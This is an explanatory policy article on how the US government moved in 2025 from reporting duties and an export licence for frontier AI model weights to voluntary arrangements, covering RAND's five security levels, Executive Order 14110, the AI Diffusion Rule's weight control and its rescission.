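# The 2025 US shift from mandatory to voluntary security for AI model weights

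## Model weights, their theft and the ways a government can protect them

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the company that built it. In 2025 the US government withdrew several rules that concerned how AI developers guard the weights of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, and turned to joint testing and cooperation with the companies. Critics say the change left a security gap, while defenders say mandates would have burdened the industry. Judging the dispute requires knowing what a thief gains from a copy and how a government can make a company guard its weights.

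### What a thief gains

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple computing units with a very large number of connections between them. Each connection multiplies the signal passing through it by a number called its weight. In training, the developer feeds the network huge amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs become useful. The trained weights are stored as files, which ran to terabytes for frontier models in 2024. That much data is hard to send out of a network unnoticed, but it would fit on hard drives that a person could carry in a bag.

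Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At that rate, GPT-4's training cost would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. Besides the weights, a thief needs only hardware and the model's architecture (the layout of its network), which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

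RAND qualified this claim, writing that "in some (though not all) cases" a thief could use the full model for a tiny fraction of its training cost (quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, 2024). A thief with little hardware cannot serve millions of customers, and the weights do not include the know-how to train the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that trend holds, matching a model stolen today will take an eighth of the computing power in two years, so a stolen copy loses value quickly. Know-how keeps its value longer, but it is in code, chat messages and people's heads. Weights can be kept on a few servers, and RAND concentrated on them partly because they are easier to guard.

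Theft also removes the developer's control over a model. Most of the strongest models are closed-weight, meaning the developer keeps the weights private and customers use the model through the developer's servers, where the company can refuse requests and close accounts. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for governments, stolen closed weights would pose risks similar to those of open ones, potentially without any of the mitigations, and closed models are more capable on average. Many safeguards are built into the weights, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, so a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version.

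The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. However, RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. The lack of known thefts is only weak evidence of safety, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

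### Why hacking ability made this a security matter

While models could do little harm, the theft of their weights was mainly a commercial loss. This changed as models became good at finding flaws in software. A hostile state with its own copy of such a model could search for weaknesses in banks, hospitals or military networks, and no developer would be able to notice or cut off its access. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from June 2026, argues that a theft could also speed up attacks before defences catch up, because defenders need longer to scale up detection and countermeasures.

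Accounts differ on how sudden the change was. OpenAI wrote in its cybersecurity action plan of April 2026 that "AI capability has reached a new level". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in testimony that year that frontier models can identify new vulnerabilities, but it saw no jump. It cited scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. In early 2025 researchers extended the trend line and predicted that scores would rise from about 60% to 87% within roughly a year. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Anthropic's Mythos later reached 93%. If the Forum is right, the arrival of dangerous models is roughly predictable, and a government that wants their weights guarded has time to prepare. It would need that time because the strongest defences take years to build.

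The same ability also threatens the companies that hold the weights. Researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of a model from its rival Anthropic, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Breaking into a company is far from copying its weights, but a theft would normally begin that way.

### RAND's five security levels

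A claim that model weights are secure is vague unless it specifies the attacker. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* therefore estimates how feasible 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins, are for five classes of attacker. It draws on interviews with about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each security level (SL) corresponds to one class of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

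| Level | Attackers the system should stop | One of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard |
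| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network |

The SL2 measure of keeping weights off employees' laptops is cheap, and it leaves a company with fewer copies to watch. Laptops can go missing or pick up malicious software. The SL4 limit on outgoing data works because the files are so large. Copying a two-terabyte model takes under five hours at one gigabit per second but about half a year at one megabit per second, during which somebody may notice. SL5 requires complete isolation, which conflicts with selling access over the internet. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* therefore exempted production use from that requirement and called for research into hardware that could close the gap.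 It judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time and said that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

The definitions offer less assurance as the attackers get stronger. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, or most of them, while at SL5 one could "plausibly" claim that it thwarts most. The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but split widely on the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against everyone, and others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and others considered both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. RAND described its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so a statement that a company meets SL3 is an expert's judgement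 with no legal force of its own.

The scale has nevertheless become the common yardstick. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the standards behind the security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with the control catalogue of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Engineers use the scale to set targets. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a way to move from SL3 to SL4 by making a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours. Journalists also use it to grade companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that puts both firms at or just below SL3.

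The most ambitious use comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft confines weights to "enclaves" inside a network with no outside connection, and each enclave has a physical cap on outgoing data. The Task Force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. Much of the work has to start years earlier, because the buildings need special construction and current AI chips lack some of the protections. The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its own staff well enough without government help, which matters for any policy, mandatory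 or voluntary, that expects companies to defend against a state on their own.

### Security, testing and misuse

Weight security keeps outsiders and disloyal insiders from copying the model. Evaluation measures what a model can do and where it is weak; a pre-deployment evaluation does this before public release. Misuse safeguards stop people with ordinary access from getting harmful help, for instance by refusing requests or blocking accounts. Officials and companies often call all three "AI security", which makes it easy to mistake progress on testing for progress on preventing theft.

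OpenAI and Anthropic gave government researchers access to their models, safety filters and training data to test how well the models resist malicious users, CyberScoop reported. The researchers came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and from Britain's AI Security Institute. Such testing can make a model much harder to abuse without making its weights any harder to steal. Misuse testing and weight security still depend on each other, because testing shows which models are dangerous enough to need SL4 or SL5, and a theft can undo the misuse safeguards altogether.

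It is less clear whether distillation counts as weight theft. In distillation, a rival sends a model many questions and trains a different model on the answers. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency have warned that Chinese AI companies do this to American frontier models. The weights never leave the developer's servers, so an isolated storage network would not help, but spotting suspicious accounts might. RAND included distillation in its list of attacks because it can produce an imitation of the weights. But preventing distillation and preventing theft require different measures, and a government can easily have a policy against one without the other.

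### The levers of government

A binding requirement is a duty that law, licence or contract can enforce against a developer. A voluntary agreement is an arrangement that the developer may decline or leave without legal penalty. Between a full statutory security standard and doing nothing, a government has several levers:

- A reporting duty makes a developer tell the government certain facts, such as how it guards its weights. The agency in charge can seek penalties for a missing or false report, though a truthful report of poor security satisfies the duty.
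- An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item, including software or data, to another country. In the United States the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, can refuse the licence or attach security conditions to it, and exporting without one can bring fines, loss of export rights or prosecution.
- A condition on land or money binds a developer that wants a federal site, grant or loan. The agency enforces it by withholding the benefit or taking it back.
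- A contract term binds companies that sell to the government, as defence contractors already know from the cybersecurity clause in their contracts. A breach can cost them payment, the contract or future business.
- A disclosure law makes developers publish their security practices. A regulator or attorney general can go to court over missing or false statements, and customers and the press supply the rest of the pressure.
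- A voluntary agreement has no legal enforcement. The developer risks its reputation and whatever it got in return, such as threat intelligence or government help with testing its defences.

Because thieves do not apply for export licences, licensing protects weights from theft only through the conditions that lawful exporters must meet. Licences also stop controlling access to a model once its developer has published the weights, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

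How well a government security measure works depends on the authority and staff behind it. Mitch and colleagues studied seven security regimes in other American industries. The electricity industry had voluntary standards for years, but some companies did not fully follow them, and Congress added penalties in 2005. Security rules for health records were mandatory from the start, but the number of federal investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 while complaints and breaches rose. The rules for high-risk chemical plants became unenforceable in 2023, when the statute behind them expired. An executive order, a president's written instruction to federal agencies, can end even more quickly, because a later president can revoke it with a signature.

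## The duty to report on weight security, 2023 to January 2025

The Biden administration began with a voluntary agreement, then added a reporting duty, and turned to an export licence for weights only in its final week. On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) announced a set of promises about AI at the White House. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) includes a promise to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights".

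### The pledges of 2023

The third of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) concerns weights. Each company agreed to treat its unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to staff whose jobs required it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and store and handle the weights in "an appropriately secure environment".

The companies could largely decide for themselves how much protection to provide. The insider-threat programme had to match what a company already did for its most valuable trade secrets, so a company that protected those poorly could meet the commitment with equally poor protection for its weights. The commitment on weights also covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2, the best models that OpenAI and Anthropic were selling.

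In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien connected the pledge to warnings from senior US officials that adversaries such as China might try to steal the companies' models. They noted that the companies had agreed to release weights only when they intended to, but had not explained how they would decide when to do so. They also questioned how much force the promises would have without legislation.

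The White House called the pledges "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Eight more companies joined in September 2023. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House described the pledges as a "bridge to government action". Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

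### What Executive Order 14110 required

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which covered subjects as different as biological weapons and workers' rights. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models".

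The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (essentially its weights) that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Examples included powerful automated hacking and helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons.

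Companies had to describe their training plans, the protections around the training process, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for a system's flaws and dangerous abilities. They also had to disclose "the ownership and possession of the model weights" and "the physical and cybersecurity measures taken to protect those model weights". Ownership and possession can differ, for instance when a developer keeps its weights in a cloud company's data centre.

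Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before training it, so the order used computing power as a stand-in for capability. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (100 trillion trillion additions, multiplications and the like). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners also had to report computing clusters that could reach 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the 10^26 threshold in a little under twelve days.

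The 10^26 threshold was high for its time. Almost a year later, BIS judged that it exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Like the 2023 pledges, the order was aimed at the next generation of models, and probably neither covered the weights of the best model on sale in 2023.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law. Its best-known power lets the government put defence orders ahead of a company's other customers. It also lets the president demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The government used this second power regularly before applying it to AI. *Statement of Thea D. Rozman-Kendler* (2024), a senior BIS official's testimony to a House subcommittee, reports more than 60 industry assessments and 150 surveys over 38 years, on subjects from textiles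 to satellite imagery. Wilfully refusing to answer is a crime, though the maximum fine is only $10,000. Individuals can also face up to a year in prison.

The order's clauses on standards, developers' reports and critical infrastructure set no minimum level of protection for weights. The order told NIST to write guidelines and best practices, which the Commerce Department later described as voluntary. It also asked officials to take steps to "mandate" security guidelines for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, but not for AI developers as such. A developer that left copies of its weights on employees' laptops, which falls short even of RAND's SL2, could have met its duty by reporting that it did so.

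### One survey and an unfinished rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. Three days later, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that officials had used the Defense Production Act to "compel" developers to report. In May, Rozman-Kendler testified that the survey asked developers what they were doing to keep their models "safe and secure", and that the answers would help the government develop standards.

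How much the government learned about weights is harder to establish. The law firm Wilson Sonsini wrote in *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* that the Commerce Department already had initial answers from major developers and providers of computing power. BIS stated that it had collected information "responsive to the requirements of section 4.2(a)", the subsection that contains the question about weights. But the department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) lists only red-team results, training plans and computing clusters as what companies had reported. Officials may have picked the items that sounded most important, and the Act keeps the answers confidential unless the president decides that national defence requires their release. Most likely, some developers described their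 protections once, in what BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) calls a "pilot survey".

BIS proposed a rule on 11 September 2024 to make the reporting regular (Federal Register, 2024). It would have covered American citizens, permanent residents and companies, including their foreign branches, as well as anyone located in the United States. They would have had to report if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquired a large enough computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies met the conditions at the time.

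Under the proposal, a company would email BIS each quarter with a list of its current and planned activities. BIS would ask how the company guarded its weights only in a follow-up questionnaire, which the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven to respond to requests for clarification. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

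CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer, internet and communications companies, objected to the pace of reporting. It asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer follow-up questions. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, criticised the use of computing thresholds to decide who should report. Others wanted BIS to collect more information. The Future of Life Institute, in *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, wanted each quarterly report to include an up-to-date overview of safety and security practices, so that BIS would not have to wait for the questionnaire to get it. The think tank IAPS, in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, suggested adding a voluntary channel for individual employees and outsiders, which would have let BIS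 learn of problems that a company had left out of its reports.

Other critics thought the government should not be using this law at all. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), an advocacy group that favours less regulation, called the rule an abuse of the Defense Production Act and asked BIS to withdraw it. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that the Act exists to boost production, stockpile goods and secure supplies, and that disclosure duties are unrelated to those goals. In June 2024, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte also told the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, that Congress had meant the Act for wartime procurement (Americans for Prosperity Foundation, *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA*, 2024).

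The critics' argument is weaker against the question about weights than against the order's broader AI safety aims. The Act expressly allows the government to gather information for studies of industry, and it is an ordinary defence concern whether a foreign power can copy a technology that the armed forces want to use. The critics have a stronger case against the form of the duty, because open-ended quarterly reporting goes further than an occasional survey. The revocation left the legal issue unsettled.

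Americans for Prosperity Foundation also warned that the reporting requirement threatened proprietary business information. BIS acknowledged that the material was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The concern is especially strong for weights, because files describing how every leading American developer guards its models would be a valuable target for the state hackers those defences are supposed to stop.

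BIS never issued a final version of the rule, so the quarterly duty never took effect.

### Whether a report alone improves security

The case for reporting rests mainly on the action it could lead to, and BIS did not claim that reporting itself would prevent theft. In the Federal Register, BIS said it needed the information to judge which models were secure enough for defence products and whether "action is needed" to make them more secure.

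In her testimony, Rozman-Kendler described a useful precedent. In 2010 the Commerce Department published an assessment of counterfeit electronics, which had been causing failures in military equipment. The assessment found weaknesses in how companies and the government bought and tested parts. After Senate hearings, Congress changed the law on government purchasing. Industry associations also wrote new procedures for managing inventory and keeping records. Rozman-Kendler was describing her own department's success, but her account is a plausible picture of how a survey can help when Congress and industry act on its findings.

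Answering the questions might have directly improved security. To report who possesses its weights, a company has to find out where the copies are, and it can then delete the ones it does not need. But most of that benefit would come from the first report.

The proposed rule also lacked some of the usual sources of pressure on developers. Because the answers were confidential, customers, investors and journalists could not have compared developers. The Act allows the government to inspect a company's records and premises, but the rule relied on written answers, and BIS had no standard for judging them. Even RAND's experts had disagreed about the stronger measures, so an official reading that a company had "strict access controls" would have struggled to judge whether they were adequate.

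The government also does not need a reporting duty to help developers. Ee and O'Brien noted that it had already briefed leading AI companies on cyber threats by the time of the July 2023 pledges. There is no public evidence that the January 2024 survey led any developer to change how it guarded its weights. If the rule had taken effect, it would mainly have given the government regular but unverified reports on who held the most capable models and how they protected them. Those reports would have had some value to officials who might have to decide quickly whether to intervene, but the rule would not have required developers to secure their weights.

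### The revocation

Donald Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal Biden's Executive Order 14110, and he did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He used Executive Order 14148, which revoked a long list of Biden's orders. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for federal AI law show Executive Order 14110 as item (ggg) on that list.

Trump gave his reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which the same notes reproduce. He credited American leadership in AI to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurial spirit. He wrote that the country must develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and that he was revoking policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation". His stated aim was to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI to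 promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

These are reasons for rejecting Biden's order as a whole. The text does not mention model weights, theft or the reports that developers had been sending to the Commerce Department, so it does not show whether the new administration considered the questions about weight security a barrier in themselves or dropped them along with the rest of the order.

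Trump told his advisers to review every measure that agencies had taken under the old order and to identify any that were, or might be, obstacles to the new policy. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those measures where the law allowed, and to grant all available exemptions in the meantime. He also gave the advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan. Little of the reporting duty was left to review, since BIS had finished its survey and the quarterly rule was still a draft that cited the revoked order as part of its authority.

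The revocation of Biden's order left in place Commerce's authority to run mandatory industry surveys, which comes from the Defense Production Act through Executive Order 13603 of 2012. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cites the 2012 order in a filing on its survey programme. As long as Congress kept the Act in force (its main powers were due to expire on 30 September 2025), BIS could still have sent developers a compulsory questionnaire about their weights, but it no longer had the president's instruction to do so. The revocation also did not release any company from its 2023 pledges, which did not depend on Biden's order.

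## The January 2025 export licence for weights and the security terms for federal land

The reporting duty required developers to describe their security but not to improve it. In its last week in office, the Biden administration went further. It issued an export rule that set conditions for sending the most powerful closed-weight models abroad, and an executive order that set conditions for building AI data centres on federal land. The Trump administration withdrew both within about six months, before any developer had to comply with either.

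### Control number 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025. Most of the rule concerns chips. Since October 2022 BIS had required licences to export advanced AI chips to China, and in 2023 it extended the requirement to other countries it was concerned about. The new rule would have extended it to the whole world, with exceptions for friendly countries and small orders. It also created a licence requirement for model weights, which US export regulations listed as item 4E091.

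The control on weights complemented the controls on chips. A hostile state cannot train a frontier model without thousands of advanced chips, so chip controls leave it one shortcut, obtaining weights that someone else has trained. Weights are also harder to contain than chips, because a single diverted copy can spread around the world. BIS saw some risk even in sending weights to a reliable company in an allied country.

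An export licence has stronger legal backing than the reporting duty had. A wilful violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the rule, can bring 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million, a hundred times the maximum fine under the Defense Production Act.

4E091 covered a model only if its developer had kept the weights private and had used at least 10^26 operations to train it, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. Later training counted towards the total, so a developer that used 0.9 × 10^26 operations on the main training run and 0.2 × 10^26 on fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to particular tasks, would have exceeded the threshold. BIS did not control smaller models because copies were already on servers around the world and foreign developers offered similar models.

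Open-weight models were exempt. BIS knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being. It mentioned small research groups that study model safety, and translation apps that small companies had built on open weights.

The exemption also narrowed the control on closed models, because nobody has a reason to divert a closed model when a better one is free to download. 4E091 therefore left out any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model on widely used benchmarks. If matching that open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, the threshold would have risen to that number, and closed models below it would have needed no licence. Developers could make this judgement themselves, using official guidance, or ask BIS for a ruling. This kept BIS from restricting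 capabilities that anyone could already download, but the control would shrink as open models caught up with closed ones.

4E091 also applied to the weights of a closed model above the threshold if a company abroad trained it on advanced chips subject to US export law. BIS believed that nobody could train a model of that size without advanced chips, and it had found that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology. It also warned American cloud providers about training such models for the US subsidiaries of foreign companies. If the parent company was Brazilian, for example, the provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to send the weights abroad, because the provider might otherwise be helping to break the law.

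### Allies, embargoed countries and everyone else

The rule sorted countries into three groups, which commentators called tiers. BIS listed 18 close allies and partners in the first group, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The third group was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. All other countries, including India, Poland, Israel and Switzerland, were in the second group.

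A middle-tier country could import chips up to a national limit for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, and approved data-centre operators could bring in more. The rules for weights treated the middle tier much more like China. BIS would have presumed refusal for any recipient headquartered outside the United States and the 18 listed countries, so an Indian company would have faced the same presumption as a Chinese one.

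Recipients headquartered in the United States or a listed country did not need a licence if they met the terms of an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. They could hold the weights anywhere except Macau and the embargoed countries, provided the building and its operator met security standards. The need for a licence therefore depended more on where a company had its headquarters than on where it kept its servers, so an American cloud company could host a covered model in Mumbai, while an Indian one needed a licence to host it in London.

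BIS's explanation of the rule is inconsistent about licence applications. In one passage BIS presumes refusal for every application involving weights, but in a later one it presumes approval for applications to send them to the listed countries. Under the operative text, it presumes refusal only when the recipient is based outside those countries.

People in the middle group could still have used American AI under these rules, because BIS put no new limits on access through apps or application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. BIS wanted the most advanced models to be usable almost everywhere but their weights to be stored in few places.

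### The standards for data centres

*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in AGORA's online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the supplement to the export regulations that contains the security conditions. BIS wrote the conditions for operators that wanted standing approval to receive large numbers of chips abroad. These operators also had to show they had no ties to the military or intelligence services of embargoed countries, and they needed permission to train a model above the threshold outside the United States and the listed allies.

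Three paragraphs of the supplement also applied to any facility that held weights under the exception. Most of the rule was due to bind exporters from 15 May 2025, but data centres had until 15 January 2026 to meet these paragraphs. They relied heavily on standards that already existed:

- For general security, BIS named NIST's control catalogue, SP 800-53, at the level of FedRAMP High. FedRAMP is the programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies, and High is its strictest level. BIS added nine controls from the same catalogue, including attempts by testers to get into the building.
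- Weights had to receive the highest rating for confidentiality, integrity and availability under FIPS 199, a federal standard for classifying information.
- Buildings had to follow parts of the Defense Department's design criteria for rooms that hold highly classified material. Server areas could have no windows, and the operator needed either a round-the-clock patrol or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes.
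- For AI systems, BIS named the National Security Agency's guidance *Deploying AI Systems Securely* and the related cybersecurity goals of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).
- For staff, it named CISA's guide to insider threats. Operators had to vet everybody with unescorted access and turn away anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country.

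The exception would have made much of this material, previously advice, a condition of lawful export. An accredited outside assessor would have had to attest every year that the data centre met the NIST controls.

BIS also set requirements specifically for weights. Operators had to store them on devices that no other organisation used. For every interface with access to the weights, they had to work out the outbound data rate it needed and limit it to that rate. Any interface fast enough to leak the whole model within six months could offer only a narrow, reviewed API. For a two-terabyte model, that threshold is about one megabit per second, so almost any useful connection would have fallen under this stricter requirement. These rules resemble RAND's SL4 measure, although BIS did not require the limits to be built into hardware.

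The conditions were demanding, but BIS did not claim they would stop the most capable states. FedRAMP High was designed to protect government data in commercial clouds, and none of the three paragraphs required the complete isolation that RAND associates with SL5.

### What one developer would have owed

If an American developer had trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and no open model was good enough to raise the threshold above that, 4E091 would have covered the weights. The table shows what the developer's position would have been from 15 January 2026 if the rule had stayed in place.

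| Where the weights go | Licence | Security conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers in the United States | Not needed | None |
| A data centre in Britain run by the developer or a British company | Not needed under the exception | The three paragraphs |
| The developer's own data centre in India | Not needed under the exception | The three paragraphs |
| An Indian company's data centre in India | Needed, with refusal presumed | For BIS to assess in the application |
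| A Chinese company in China | Needed, with refusal presumed | For BIS to assess, if it got that far |

Within the United States, the developer would have had to be careful only about showing controlled technology to foreigners, which can count as an export under US law. BIS exempted the permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or a listed country, so the developer could have kept its foreign engineers, but a short-term visitor from a middle-tier country might have been a problem.

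The rule is ambiguous about whether the security standards applied in Britain. The text of the exception makes them a condition for exporting weights in general, but a paragraph for approved chip holders can be read as applying them only to facilities outside the allied countries. A careful lawyer would have told the developer to meet them in London as well as in Mumbai. The developer would not have needed BIS's approval beforehand in either city, but it would have had to keep records. If the data centre did not meet the standards, the developer would have exported without a licence.

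The developer would also have needed a licence to send the weights to its own data centre in China, because the exception did not cover embargoed countries. But the rule would not have prevented the developer from selling API access to Chinese customers or publishing the weights. Publication would have made the weights available in China within minutes and removed them from the control.

For anyone worried about theft, the first row is the weakest point. The developer could have kept its weights in Virginia with security no better than SL1 without facing any requirements under the rule, while the same files in London would have required guards, vetted staff and a yearly audit. BIS drew this line because export law covers what leaves the country. But it also believed that developers held their most advanced closed weights closely, and many of the copies worth stealing were presumably in the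 United States. A developer that ran the same model in several countries might have found it simpler to use one standard everywhere, which could have improved security at home too, but this is a guess about company behaviour that nobody had time to test.

### The rescission and what remains

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) states that companies could use some of the new exceptions at once and had 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with the rule. On 13 May the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule, and its head told enforcement officers not to enforce it.

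BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and imposed burdensome requirements on companies. It also said that downgrading dozens of countries to second-tier status would have harmed US relations with them. It said it would publish a formal notice of rescission and replace the rule later.

These reasons fit the chip controls better than the control on weights. The complaint about the tiers does apply to weights, since a Polish or Indian company would have had little chance of obtaining its own copy of a leading closed model. The complaint about burden applies less clearly. Few models were near the threshold at the time, a developer could avoid every condition by keeping its weights in the United States, and BIS expected the entire rule to produce only about 800 additional filings. That estimate leaves out the cost of securing data centres abroad, which would have been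 the real burden of hosting weights there. BIS could have kept 4E091 and dropped the limits on chips, and its announcement did not explain why it also removed the control on weights.

An instruction not to enforce a rule does not remove it from the regulations. In July 2026, the Federal Register's online record for the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) rule linked to a 2025 entry in the government's regulatory agenda titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". That entry announces a plan, but the record listed no published rescission or replacement, so the wording of 4E091 may still be in the regulations. AGORA calls the rule "now defunct", which is accurate in practice even if the rule formally remains.

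As of late 2026, therefore, the US is most likely not enforcing any export control specific to model weights. A developer thinking of hosting a frontier model abroad would still be unwise to assume this will last. The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS change its rules without a period of public comment, so the bureau could bring back a control on weights as quickly as it dropped the January 2025 one.

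Older export law still applies to unpublished weights, as it does to other technology. A developer needs a licence to send them to a company on BIS's blacklist, the Entity List, or to a military user in China, and the embargoes on countries such as Iran and North Korea also cover them. These restrictions depend on who receives the weights and set no standard for how a lawful recipient must protect them.

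The government can use chip export licences to set security requirements for model weights indirectly. A company that wants to run a frontier model abroad needs a data centre full of advanced chips, and the chip controls that BIS adopted before 2025 did not depend on the Diffusion Rule. Under those controls, exporters needed a licence to ship the chips to Gulf states such as the United Arab Emirates, and BIS could attach security conditions to it. Exporters needed no licence for India and many other middle-tier countries, so BIS could not attach conditions there.

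### Security terms for federal land

Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), on 14 January 2025, the day before BIS published the export rule. The order was meant to speed up the building of AI data centres in the United States. The Departments of Defense and Energy were each to look for at least three sites on their land that private companies could lease for a "frontier AI data center", one able to develop models close to or beyond the state of the art. Construction was to start by 1 January 2026, with the sites at full capacity by the end of 2027.

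Companies would have had to compete for the sites. Each applicant was to submit plans for its AI training there and for what Biden's order called lab security, including limits on who and what could enter. The two departments would then have judged the applications on 16 criteria, including the proposed security measures, financing, energy use and labour standards.

The leases would have required developers to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security. These standards were to protect everything "developed, acquired, modified, used, or stored at the site", and the order expressly included model weights. The Commerce Department was to choose the standards through NIST and its AI Safety Institute, after consulting defence, energy and intelligence officials. The institute was also to write new security guidelines for frontier training. The leases would have made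 some of NIST's voluntary guidelines compulsory for a small group of developers.

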